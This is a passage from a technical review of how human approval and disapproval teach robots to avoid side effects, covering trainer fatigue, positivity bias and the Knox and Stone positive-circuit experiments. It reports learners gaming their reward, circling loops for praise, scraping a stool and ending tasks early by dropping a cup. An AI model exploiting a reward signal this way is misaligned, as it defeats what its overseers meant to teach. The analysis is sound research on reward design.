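The instructions may explain part of that. They asked people to press a key if the agent had made a good or a bad move, which left people little room to decide that feedback was unnecessary. In the next experiment, in which some agents played worse on purpose, the researchers asked people to press a key only if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish. The group whose agents always played their best gave less feedback than the nearly identical teaching group in the first experiment. The researchers did not randomly assign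 people to the two wordings, but a change in wording can plausibly be mistaken for a change in the trainer's mood. Feedback rates from different sessions are comparable only if the wording stays the same.

### Judging an action against the robot's habits

Several studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out that fatigue and policy-dependent feedback could both explain this decline. They tested policy dependence directly by checking whether people judge the same action differently after different histories.

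Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided the green tiles but stepped left first, which lengthened its route. A good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer had to set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (a treat).

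The dog followed a preset program over three training runs. In the first two, its behaviour matched its label. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so every trainer judged the same first step to the left.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean score for the step left | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, trainers gave the step a slightly positive score when it improved on bad behaviour and a negative score when it followed alright or good behaviour. Scores varied a lot between trainers, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points. For dogs that had behaved badly, the gap between the mean and the median suggests that a minority of trainers still scored the step harshly.

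MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) measures how good action a is in state s, including its later consequences. V(s) is the average of Q over the robot's possible actions in that state, weighted by how often it chooses each. The researchers built a learning algorithm on this idea.

The formula shows why praise would fade even if the trainer never tired. Suppose the trainer values the detour round the armchair at 10 and the path through the vase at 0. When the robot takes each path half the time, V is 5, so the detour earns +5 and the collision −5. When the robot takes the detour nine times in ten, V rises to 9, so the detour earns only +1 and the collision −9. As the robot improves, such a trainer praises it less and objects more strongly to its mistakes.

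The dog data fit that formula only loosely. The formula predicts a score near zero for an alright dog that repeats its usual step, because the dog is no better or worse than before, and the lowest score for a good dog that got worse. Instead, the alright dogs received the lowest mean score, though the difference between alright and good dogs was not statistically significant. Perhaps people were annoyed to see the dog make the same mistake for the third time. The experiment clearly shows that past behaviour affects whether people judge a step positively or negatively, but it shows less about the exact rule. Because everyone had to answer after every step, it could not measure how often people would press a key if they could stay silent.

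The change of sign is a bigger worry for a penalty function than the fading praise. The step to the left was slow but harmless, yet people whose dogs had been doing better disapproved of it, and a robot that treats disapproval as a sign of damage would penalize it. The opposite error seems just as possible. If a robot has been smashing glasses and now only knocks over a plant, a relieved owner may approve, leaving the penalty for hitting plants at zero. Neither case appears in the experiment, where the only hazard was a coloured tile, but both follow if people judge side effects the way they judged the dog.

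Continuous scores may drift in a similar way. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from people who score an agent while it acts, assumes that a person's standard holds steady for only about five seconds, or ten consecutive scores. Within each window, it compares scores with one another and ignores their absolute level. The five-second length is a design choice, not a measurement of how long people stay consistent.

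### When feedback seems to do nothing

In Sophie's Kitchen, many trainers stopped sending object messages, which seemed to have no effect, while they were sending more messages per action overall. Tiredness would have reduced both the object messages and the overall rate. Isbell and colleagues had likewise expected Cobot's users to lose interest unless their training had a clear effect, so they designed Cobot to learn quickly, even though it received fewer than 700 training events a month.

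This seems to conflict with the behavior of the critics in the Tetris study, who kept giving feedback although they thought it would have no effect. Both findings can hold if people keep giving feedback they consider futile when someone has asked them for it, but stop when the choice is theirs, as it is for an owner at home.

A direct test would give half the trainers a robot that visibly reacts to disapproval, such as by stopping and backing up, and the other half a robot that stores the signal and carries on. If only the second group's feedback falls, the cause was trainers' belief about whether their feedback had an effect. Another option is to tell trainers what the robot has learned from them. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle game. People taught it better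 when they could see how closely what it had learned matched what they meant to teach than when they saw only its performance or nothing. The researchers aimed to improve teaching rather than increase the amount of it, so whether such a display also keeps people giving feedback is still to be tested.

### Boredom and tiredness

Bored trainers can express disapproval instead of going silent. User O, one of Cobot's regulars, seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated the same one. O's feedback reflected this, and Cobot learned from it. Someone training a household robot could similarly disapprove of harmless moves merely from having seen them too often. A rising share of disapproval for moves that an independent judge rates as harmless would be a sign of this.

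Few studies of people training robots are set up to detect tiredness. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Eight reported the total number of feedback signals they collected, but a total for the session can't show whether people slowed down in the second half. Two looked at whether the feedback was correct and one at its timing. Five measured cognitive load, typically with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was.

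In one experiment, 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot fetched and carried. They gave the robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it kept enough distance from others. The program prompted one group for feedback after every third crate, while the other group gave it whenever they liked. The prompted group gave 9.22 judgments on average and the other group 5.24, with no credible difference in cognitive load. A few extra judgments therefore seem to take little extra effort, at least in sessions capped at 15 minutes. Participants reported their cognitive load only once, in a questionnaire at the end, so the experiment could not show whether effort rose during the session.

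Longer and heavier judging does tire people. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied ways to personalise assistive robots for people with paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot and gave their preferences by several methods. In one method, which relied on comparisons, they completed only about 41 before a 30-minute limit, or one every 44 seconds. The paper describes their fatigue as severe. One participant was still tired when starting the next method and rated it as unusually burdensome. A key press takes much less effort than a comparison, so the half-hour limit doesn't show how long a trainer can watch a robot, but the carry-over is a reason not to schedule a feedback session straight after other demanding work.

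Tired people may also keep answering without thinking. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines this in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. It measures the average length of runs of identical labels, which rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The rise was clear for two people and weak for the third. Runs of five or more became common for those two from the fifth batch onward, in the same batches where agreement between the labellers fell most steeply.

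The same measure would work on a log of approvals and disapprovals if it were corrected for how common each answer is. Runs of identical answers get longer whenever one answer becomes more common, even if the trainer is fully alert. If answers came in random order with a share p of approvals, the average run would be about 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2.4 when 70% are approvals and 5.6 when 90% are. Runs will therefore lengthen as the robot improves, and only runs well above the expected length suggest that the trainer has stopped looking.

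Trainers improve with practice, which can hide tiredness early in a session. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) reports that pairs of people got better at controlling a humanoid robot together over four blocks. On the harder of two flipping tasks, the time they needed fell by about 25% per block, with medians of 81, 60, 65 and 39 seconds, and five of the eight failed attempts came in the first block. Pressing two keys to give feedback takes less practice than steering a robot, but trainers still need some time to learn what the robot does and what counts as a good move. The first few minutes are therefore a poor baseline for judging a later decline.

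To tell tiredness from boredom, an experimenter can split the trainers into three groups halfway through. One group takes a ten-minute break and returns to the same task, another moves to a new room and a new task without a break, and the third carries on as before. If the share of harmful moves that draw disapproval recovers mainly after the break, the trainers were tired. If it recovers mainly after the change of task, they were bored, and a longer rest would have returned them to the same task that bored them.

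## Estimating what missing disapproval does to the penalty

We can also use a log of how often a trainer objected to harmful moves to predict what the robot will learn from them. In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 moves while a trainer watches, and 50 of them cause a side effect, 25 in each half of the session. The trainer disapproves of 40% of the harmful moves in the first half and 10% in the second. Averaged over many such sessions, that is 10 plus 2.5, so the trainer disapproves of 12.5 of the 50 harmful moves, or one in four.

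Suppose that each disapproval counts as a penalty of 10 and every other move counts as 0. That includes silence, meaning any move the trainer could have judged but gave no feedback on. A model that averages these values over the harmful moves learns a penalty of

(12.5 × 10 + 37.5 × 0) / 50 = 2.5

In the household example, the shortcut through the vase saves four moves, worth 4 in task reward. With a penalty of 2.5 for breaking the vase, the robot loses 8.5 by taking the shortcut and 10 by taking the detour, so it breaks the vase. It has learned that breaking things is bad, but the penalty is too small to outweigh four extra moves.

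The robot takes the detour only if the penalty exceeds 4, so the trainer has to disapprove of more than 40% of the harmful moves. The trainer in the example disapproved of 40% while fresh. If that rate had held all session, the penalty would have been exactly 4 and the two routes would have tied. With these numbers, the trainer's initial reluctance takes 6 points off the penalty and the later decline takes off another 1.5. For a trainer who began at 90% and fell to 10%, the decline would lower the penalty more than the initial reluctance.

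In 95% of such sessions, the robot would receive between about 7 and 18 disapprovals, which gives a penalty between 1.4 and 3.6. Protecting the vase takes more than 20 disapprovals, and fewer than one session in a hundred would produce that many by chance.

### What it costs to treat silence as "safe"

If the trainer in the example gives no praise at all, about 987 moves pass in silence, and 96% of them are harmless. Treating silence as "safe" therefore gives the robot hundreds of correct examples of acceptable behaviour without anyone pressing a key, but it also mislabels the other 4%, which cause three quarters of all the damage. Adaptive feedback selection, the scheme Anand and Saisubramanian's robot uses to choose its questions, starts by labelling every action safe, so an action keeps that label if nobody answers the question about it.

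The robot could instead ignore silent moves, as a TAMER agent does. If the trainer never praised a harmful move, the robot would average only the 12.5 disapprovals, and the penalty would return to 10 however tired the trainer was. But if the trainer also approved 20 of the harmful moves, the average would be 12.5 × 10 / 32.5, or about 3.8, and the robot would break the vase again. With 15 undeserved approvals, the average would be about 4.5, just enough for the robot to take the detour. Ignoring silence therefore corrects much of the error from fatigue but none of the error from misplaced praise. A more careful rule would estimate the probability that a silent trainer disapproves.

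Saisubramanian and colleagues' slack method works with any penalty above zero, so even 2.5 would send the robot round the armchair. If a classifier assigns the penalties, though, the penalty can easily be exactly zero, and the method then fails.

### Scarce labels, late hazards and misplaced praise

When some disapproval is missing, the averaging model still gives a reduced penalty. Anand and Saisubramanian's random forest may give none, because it assigns the same label to every collision with a vase on a bare floor. Suppose that all 50 harmful moves are such collisions, with about 12 labeled "unacceptable" and about 38 labeled "acceptable". The most accurate single label is then "acceptable", so the penalty is 0 instead of 2.5, and increasing its weight cannot help. The classifier does better than the average when the trainer objects to more than half of the collisions. At 60%, the penalty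 is 10 with the classifier and 6 with the average.

Accuracy, the usual check on a classifier, would not reveal the problem. A classifier that calls all 1,000 moves harmless agrees with almost 99% of the trainer's labels and is right on 95% of the moves. Anand and Saisubramanian also tune their classifier by threefold cross-validation, which means training on two thirds of the labels and testing on the remaining third, three times. With 12 disapprovals in the session, each test would contain about four, too few to choose settings on. It is more useful to have an independent judge label collisions and then check how many of them the classifier flags.

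The penalty also depends on when the side effects happen. Suppose that the 25 early side effects were all collisions with vases in the living room, and the 25 late ones were all collisions with a lamp in the bedroom, where the robot went only after it had learned the first route. Averaging would give the vases a penalty of 4 and the lamp a penalty of 1, even if the owner would mind both equally. Rare hazards are the most likely to be underpenalized in this way. If a robot has a one in 500 chance of meeting a hazard on any move, there is a 37% chance that it will not meet the hazard in the first 500 moves, when the trainer is most responsive.

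Policy-dependent feedback could instead make trainers object more strongly to a late collision. Nobody has tested whether this would outweigh tiredness when something breaks.

Approval can also be credited to the move that did the damage. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated a trainer whose feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. To handle such delays, Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network, applies each signal to several recent moves. Suppose a fast-moving robot scrapes the table's edge and puts the cup down one move later. The owner, pleased to have the cup, presses the approval key once. If the program applies that press to the last three moves, it records approval for the scrape. If the owner had also pressed the disapproval key for the scrape, a model that minimises squared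 error would predict 0, halfway between −1 and +1.

A household robot that takes several seconds over each move mostly avoids this, but slowness doesn't help when one move both finishes the task and causes the damage. If the robot puts the cup down on an open book, the owner may approve of the delivery before noticing the ring on the page.

Sometimes the trainer can't see the damage. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a similar problem in small language models that retrained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted that day. In one customer service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not whether the agent had done the job. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customers had thanked the agent for. In a shopping task where users did know the outcome, an earlier version of that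 model mistook polite resignation for success, and three of its five runs collapsed. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping task, a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts went with a worse final result (a rank correlation of −0.81). These were text agents with simulated users, so the figures don't carry over to robots. The mechanism could, though, because an owner in the next room may thank the robot for the cup without knowing that it damaged the vase.

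### No direct measurement

No published study appears to have measured positivity bias or trainer fatigue in people's disapproval of side effects. The claim that this bias and fatigue lower a learned penalty is an inference from studies of people teaching tasks and from arithmetic like that above.

In Sophie's Kitchen, some of the simulated robot's mistakes were destructive, but the program punished these "disasters" itself, so the study didn't test whether people would have punished them otherwise. The game's log recorded both disasters and trainers' messages, but Thomaz and colleagues reported no count of how trainers responded to disasters.

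In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, however, people did scold a muddy child for stepping on a white carpet, and he learned to keep off it. But they knew from the instructions that the carpet mattered, and they were judging a child in a short game. An owner who hasn't been told what to protect may react differently to a robot in its third week.

### Simulated trainers

Researchers often study missing and mistaken feedback by writing a program to act as the trainer. They usually vary the probability that the program responds to an action (its frequency) and the probability that the response is correct (its consistency).

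In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues used simplified versions of Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid. They marked the best action in every state by hand, and a simulated trainer used those marks to label the learner's actions "right" or "wrong". The learner also learned from the game's score. They compared four ways of using the feedback, each over 500 runs of 300 games. Their method, Advise, treats each signal as evidence about which action is best. Reward Shaping adds the signal to the game's reward, while Action Biasing and Control Sharing use it to influence the choice of action.

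The table gives their results for Pac-Man. A value of 0 means no gain over learning from the score alone, and 1 would be the largest possible gain.

| Method | Feedback on every action, always right | Feedback on one action in ten, always right | Feedback on every action, right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.47 |
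| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.01 | −2.87 |

The paper's table headings swap the settings of the last two cases, and the columns here follow its text. Rare but correct feedback helped every method a little, though much less than constant feedback did. With frequent feedback that was barely more accurate than a coin toss, Advise performed about as well as it would have without a trainer, and the other methods performed worse than they would have without one.

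Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, found an even sharper contrast between frequency and consistency. Their simulated robot had to wipe a table, moving a cup out of the way. A second program, already trained on the task, sometimes advised it on its next action, which gives more information than approval or disapproval. The researchers trained 100 learners for 3,000 attempts each. Raising the frequency of advice from 25% to 100% made little difference, but small changes in consistency had a large effect. Advice that was right 80% of the time was about as good as none, while advice that was right 95% of the time was nearly as good as perfect advice. Bad advice hurt learning because it often led to a failure, which ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

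Correcting a robot's mistakes too often can hurt its learning. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to reach targets. A program checked each movement with a fixed probability and made the arm undo it if it had gone further from the target. They tested 11 probabilities from 0 to 0.99 on five arm configurations, with 20 agents for each combination. On a seven-joint arm, when the fastest learners' failure rate had fallen to 25%, agents checked 30% of the time were missing about 17 percentage points fewer targets than agents that were never checked. Agents checked 99% of the time were missing about 61 points more. Harnack and colleagues suggest that an agent under constant correction rarely encounters the bad positions it needs to learn to escape. On a smaller,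 four-joint arm, near-constant correction cut early failures by about 50 points, but those agents' best result was about 3 points worse than that of agents without correction.

The best correction rate also changed during training. On a two-joint arm, Harnack and colleagues started with no correction, raised its probability to 50% at the 14th pass through the training targets and to 99% at the 18th, and got better overall results than with fixed rates. A trainer who tires does the opposite, correcting less over time. On the smaller four-joint arm, however, correcting often at first and less often later would have suited the learner well, so trainer fatigue may do little harm in some tasks. It seems more likely to harm a penalty, because a household robot cannot undo a broken vase as the arm could undo a bad movement.

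### When feedback stops or contains errors

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested learners that work out a reward function from a simulated teacher's choice of the better clip in each pair. One version of the teacher skipped a pair whenever neither clip showed the desired behaviour well enough, and another gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Skipping did little harm, and with a simulated four-legged walker it gave better results than answering every question correctly. Wrong answers often led to poor performance.

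Like a trainer who keeps quiet about bad behaviour, this teacher stays silent exactly when both clips are poor. But the learner discards the skipped question, whereas a penalty function that treats silence as "safe" would record a good mark for both clips. The result supports the earlier arithmetic, in which ignoring silence did much less harm than counting it as approval. However, the teacher skipped questions by a fixed rule, not because of fatigue.

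Arakawa and colleagues simulated a trainer who gave feedback for the first 30 attempts and then stopped. The learners had to find a way through an 8 × 8 maze or pick up and deliver a taxi passenger. Deep TAMER, which learns only from the trainer, stopped improving when the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER, which combines Deep TAMER with a standard learner that uses the task's own reward, continued to improve. Less frequent feedback slowed every method they tried, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly.

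A household robot's reward for delivering the cup doesn't cover the vase, so when the trainer falls silent, the robot has no other evidence for learning the penalty. Deep TAMER is in much the same position, as are the learners that Lee and colleagues tested, which work out their whole reward from the teacher's choices. DQN-TAMER and the learners in the studies of frequency and consistency also had a game score or a reward for reaching the target, from which they could learn that they had gone wrong even when the trainer was silent.

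Skewed feedback has been tested much less than sparse or random feedback. Eggers and colleagues ran three small trials in which they fixed the share of positive feedback. When half the signals were positive, their modified TAMER, which randomly inserts negative feedback, reached a positive total reward by the sixth attempt. When two thirds were positive, ordinary TAMER's total reward never rose above −18. They conclude that a robot that receives more praise will have more trouble learning the goal. The two results come from different versions of the algorithm, so they can't isolate the effect of praise, but the direction fits the rest of the evidence.

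### What simulated trainers cannot show

Most of these simulations describe a trainer's accuracy with a single number, which can hide the error that matters for side effects. If silence counts as "safe", the trainer in the 1,000-move example labels all 950 harmless moves and 12.5 of the harmful ones correctly. That is a consistency of 96%, slightly above the 95% that Cruz and colleagues found almost as good as perfect advice, but the robot still breaks the vase. A trainer who approved every move would be right 95% of the time and would teach the robot nothing about damage.

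*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) simulates a learner that estimates the consistency of eight trainers, whose true values ran from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates moved towards the true values even though each trainer responded to only a fifth of the learner's actions. A trainer who is always wrong was as useful as one who is always right, because the learner can reverse the answers once it knows they are wrong. Reversal can't help with a trainer who approves of everything, because that trainer responds the same way to harmful and harmless moves, and no estimate of overall consistency will separate the two.

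Simulated trainers also respond at whatever rate the experimenter chooses. Experiments with them can show what happens to a learner if disapproval falls from 40% to 10%, but not whether people's disapproval falls that far, or whether a broken vase would make an inattentive person pay attention again. Simulated trainers usually judge actions against a fixed list of right answers, so they can't reproduce training strategies that depend on standards shifting as the robot improves. MacGlashan and colleagues describe such strategies, for example praising a mediocre action while it is an improvement and then criticising it once the learner can do better.

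Tests with people are less common than they should be. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that experiments on policy shaping, which includes Advise, used a simulated trainer and still needed to be tested with human users. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than their inventors. The same paper trained its own method on ratings from eight people and found only a small gap in performance compared with simulated ratings. But the people were rating recorded behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often they would have objected if they had been free to say nothing.

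Simulation can still help estimate how much harm a measured disapproval rate would do. The person collecting feedback can take separate rates for harmful and harmless moves in each part of the session from a real log, give them to a simulated trainer, and see which route the robot chooses. But the rates from a log can be imprecise. If a trainer objects to 12 of 20 staged collisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. At 39%, the averaging model gives a penalty of 3.9 and the classifier gives 0, and the robot breaks the vase with either model. At 81%, it goes round the armchair with both.

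## Choosing a learning rule for mostly positive feedback

The robot in those calculations counted approval as zero and disapproval as a penalty. Too much praise could keep it from learning that a side effect was bad, but could never give it a reason to cause one. Many learning rules instead treat each key press as a reward to collect. Under such a rule, praise can teach a robot the wrong behavior even when the trainer objects to every harmful move.

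### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

The dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments often created positive circuits, loops of behaviour that earn net positive reward on each lap. How tempting a loop is depends on the discount factor, γ. If a loop earns r per step on average and the robot goes round it for ever, the total is S = r + γr + γ²r + …, which is the same as S = r + γS, so

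S = r / (1 − γ)

Knox and Stone give the example of a loop that averages 0.5 per step, which is worth about 50 when γ is 0.99. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, and the praise ends with it. If the trainer marks the last step with one press worth +1, finishing is worth 1, and the trainer would have to press the key about 50 times for that step to match the loop. When γ is 1, the loop's value is infinite and no number of presses is enough. When γ is below 0.5, one press makes finishing worth more than the loop.

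By the same arithmetic, a robot can keep repeating an action its owner disapproves of. Suppose a household robot can circle a stool in four moves. Its owner praises three of them, which look like progress, and disapproves of the fourth, which scrapes the stool. Each lap earns +1, +1, +1 and −1, an average of 0.5 per move, so at γ = 0.99 circling forever is worth between 49 and 51, depending on where the robot starts. Even though the owner disapproves promptly and the program credits the disapproval to the right move, the robot keeps scraping the stool because three rewards follow each scrape. A robot about to scrape the stool still does better by continuing than by stopping if γ + γ² + γ³ > 1, which is true when γ is above about 0.54. The owner would have to give the scrape −3 to cancel the three rewards.

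### Nineteen drivers' rewards

Knox and Stone noticed that every earlier system for learning from human reward had discounted future reward more steeply than is usual in reinforcement learning, where γ is rarely below 0.9. Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75. A project on controlling a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value. TAMER effectively uses 0. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and Knox and Stone suspected that positive circuits explained it.

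They tested the idea on rocking a car up a hill. From the logs of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents, they built 19 models of human reward and gave each one to a new learner, which tried to maximize the predicted reward. Each learner had 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

All 19 learners got the worst possible score over their last 500 attempts with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. The learners were still learning, since all 19 collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles. Performance was often good at first and then collapsed, so a short test could have missed the problem.

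The people whose feedback was used to build these models had trained agents that considered only the next action. They might have given different feedback to a far-sighted agent, so Knox and Stone ran another experiment in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested.

### Five discount factors in a grid

For this they wrote VI-TAMER, which runs two processes side by side. One, taken from TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's feedback. The other is value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly recalculates how much reward can follow from each state. The program updated all 30 squares of a small maze every 20 milliseconds, about 40 times per robot step, so the robot nearly always had the best plan for the feedback it had received. If it still failed to reach the goal, the cause was the objective it was maximising.

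Trainers taught a simulated robot called Kermitbot to find water that was at least 19 steps from the start. The session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five discount factors. They excluded faulty logs and people who gave almost no feedback, which left 42 trainers.

| Discount factor | Trainers | Balance of reward and punishment |
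|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | All gave more reward |
| 0.7 | 8 | 5 gave more reward, 2 more punishment, 1 equal amounts |
| 0.9 | 10 | Not given separately |
| 0.99 | 7 | With the group below, most gave more punishment |
| 1 | 7 | With the group above, most gave more punishment |

Robots did worse as the discount factor γ rose. Fewer reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.03), and fewer still at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could have been due to chance. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any robot that reached it.

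Feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers (83.3%) left at least one positive circuit. The article's results and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone's earlier paper on the same experiment, both give this figure. The article's overview gives 86.6%, and Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7%, which is actually the share of trainers who gave more reward than punishment. The seven trainers who avoided positive circuits all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment. Avoiding them therefore took a trainer much harsher than average, and about half of those who punished more than they rewarded still left at least one.

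Knox and Stone suggest that people adjust their feedback when a far-sighted robot fails to respond to reward. If so, a 70% share of praise measured with one learning rule may not hold with another. A rise in punishment also does not mean that trainers have become better at spotting harm. A trainer may punish harmless moves just to get the robot out of a loop, and a penalty function would record those moves as damage.

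### Acting on immediate feedback, or never finishing

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, as TAMER does, so that praise three moves later can't make up for a disapproved move. The robot next to the stool then compares the predicted −1 for the scrape with the predictions for its other moves and chooses the move with the highest prediction.

A robot with γ at 0 doesn't learn the goal. It learns only which move the trainer liked in which place, so the trainer has to teach every step. A far-sighted robot can learn from one reward at the water that the water is worth reaching, and can find its own way there. Knox and Stone describe setting γ to 0 as forcing the trainer to micromanage, which is a poor fit for people whose feedback dwindles.

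Their alternative was to keep γ high and remove the end of the task. In the continuing version of the maze, a robot that reaches the water goes straight back to the start, and the learner treats this as one more step, so finishing no longer cuts off the praise. Uniform excess praise also no longer misleads a good planner. If a trainer adds the same bonus c to the feedback for every step, every policy gains c/(1 − γ), so the best one stays best. In a task that ends, the same bonus favours policies that take longer.

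Knox and Stone repeated the five-way comparison with this version, keeping 107 trainers after filtering. Success no longer fell as γ rose, except at γ = 1, which makes little sense for an endless task. The γ = 0.99 group had the highest share of robots that reached the water five times, but its lead was not statistically significant. For γ up to 0.9, more praise was now associated with more success, as one would expect. Knox and Stone describe this result as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from live human reward.

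They then tested whether the successful robots had learned more than the route. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 could find the water from all ten test squares off the shortest path. When an obstacle blocked that path, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The groups may have seen different parts of the maze during training, which makes the comparison slightly less certain, but the difference in the blocked maze is large. A household robot faces the same kind of change when its owner moves an armchair.

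The continuing version doesn't solve the problem of the scraped stool. The robot compares the loop with an endless series of deliveries, and its choice depends on which moves the owner praises. If the owner praises all ten moves of the detour, deliveries average 1 per step and are worth about 100, compared with 50 for the loop. If the owner praises only the arrival, deliveries average 0.1 and are worth about 10, so the robot goes back to the stool. An owner could cause this by tiring of praising routine moves, even if they still approve of them.

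### When the robot plans only near where it stands

VI-TAMER could update every square because there were only 30. A robot in a house has far too many states for that, and most practical methods concentrate their updates on states the robot can reach soon. Knox and Stone call this local bias. They tested it with aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-step paths from the robot's current position and updates only the states on them.

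In the continuing maze with γ at 0.99, robots first reached the water after an average of 93 steps with the full planner (median 70) and 272 steps with the local planner (median 250). The full planner made about eight times as many updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference, since four times the computing would have deepened the local planner's exhaustive search by less than one step.

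They attribute this to the mostly positive feedback. Every state starts with a value of zero, and praise raises the values of the states the robot visits, while unvisited states stay at zero. The robot therefore returns to familiar squares, which raises their values further. It never gets near the water, so the trainer cannot reward it there.

Starting every unseen state at a high value would encourage the robot to explore, but Knox and Stone warn that exhaustive exploration would "frustrate, exhaust, and confuse the trainer", because the robot would keep doing things the trainer had just told it not to do. In 2013 they ruled the idea out for complex tasks. In a later article they are a little more hopeful about a milder version, such as starting unseen states at the average reward, but they do not test it.

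Local bias can help or hurt with side effects. A robot that stays in the living room because people praised it there won't break the lamp in the bedroom, but if it goes into the bedroom later, its owner may be paying less attention.

Removing the end of the task helped less once planning was local. In the maze, the continuing and ending versions had similar results on all three main measures. Robots in the continuing version seemed less likely to slip back after a perfect run (four of 11, against seven of nine), but the numbers are too small to be sure. In the car task, with the 19 old reward models and another locally biased learner, the continuing version did better at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per attempt at 0.3 and about 153 at 0.99. Its best average, at γ = 0.7, was only 8 steps better than at γ = 0, which could be chance, and results got steadily worse above 0.7.

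### A pit between the start and the water

Punishing every step is a crude way to eliminate positive circuits, and it makes the robot hurry to the end. Knox and Stone added a "black pit" to the maze, closer to the start than the water, so that a robot punished for everything would hurry into the pit. Falling in sent the robot back to the start. They tested both versions of the task with both planners, using a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 throughout and 14 to 16 trainers in each group.

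The full planner in the continuing version did best again. It beat the same planner in the ending version on all three measures (p from <0.0001 to 0.013). Its lead over the local planner in the continuing version was clear only in the time taken to first reach the water. Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between the two versions of the task for the local planner, but it didn't.

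Better planning does not help when the reward being maximised is wrong. In the version that ended at the water or the pit, the local planner unexpectedly did better than the full planner at reaching the water ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone think the local planner was less likely to find the positive circuits, so it sometimes wandered to the water while the full planner kept collecting praise.

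The pit example also applies to the household robot, because its task reward of −1 per move punishes every move. Suppose that dropping the cup ends the attempt. A robot that drops it on the third move gets a total of −3, compared with −10 for carrying it round the armchair, so it will drop the cup unless someone has penalised that. An engineer can prevent this case by making the task reward depend on delivery. But any unforeseen event that ends the job early would also give a higher total than finishing it, and the robot needs disapproval to learn to avoid that event.

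### Reading feedback as a comparison

TAMER and VI-TAMER both learn a fixed number for each action in each state. The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on their idea of feedback as a comparison is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic learner normally has two parts, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. COACH has no critic, because the trainer does that job. After action a in state s, the program changes the policy's parameters, θ, by

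Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the trainer's signal, α is a step size and π(s, a) is the probability of taking the action. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which θ has to move to make the action more likely. Dividing by the probability stops common actions from gaining an advantage just because the robot takes them more often.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to take the path through the vase or the detour, and α is 0.5. The policy stores one preference number for each path and converts them to probabilities with softmax. One disapproval of the vase path cuts its probability from 50% to about 38%. One approval of the detour has the same effect, because the two probabilities add up to 100%. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and the probabilities don't change.

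COACH also copes with one kind of generous trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the rule still moves the robot towards a better policy, on average, if the trainer's signal is the true value of the action minus any amount that depends only on the state. A trainer who adds a bonus of 0.3 to every judgment meets that condition. For a far-sighted robot that treats feedback as reward to collect, the same bonus adds up to 30 at γ = 0.99, just for staying in play. Because COACH's guarantee holds only on average, a robot that gets praise for whatever it tries first will do more of it over a short session.

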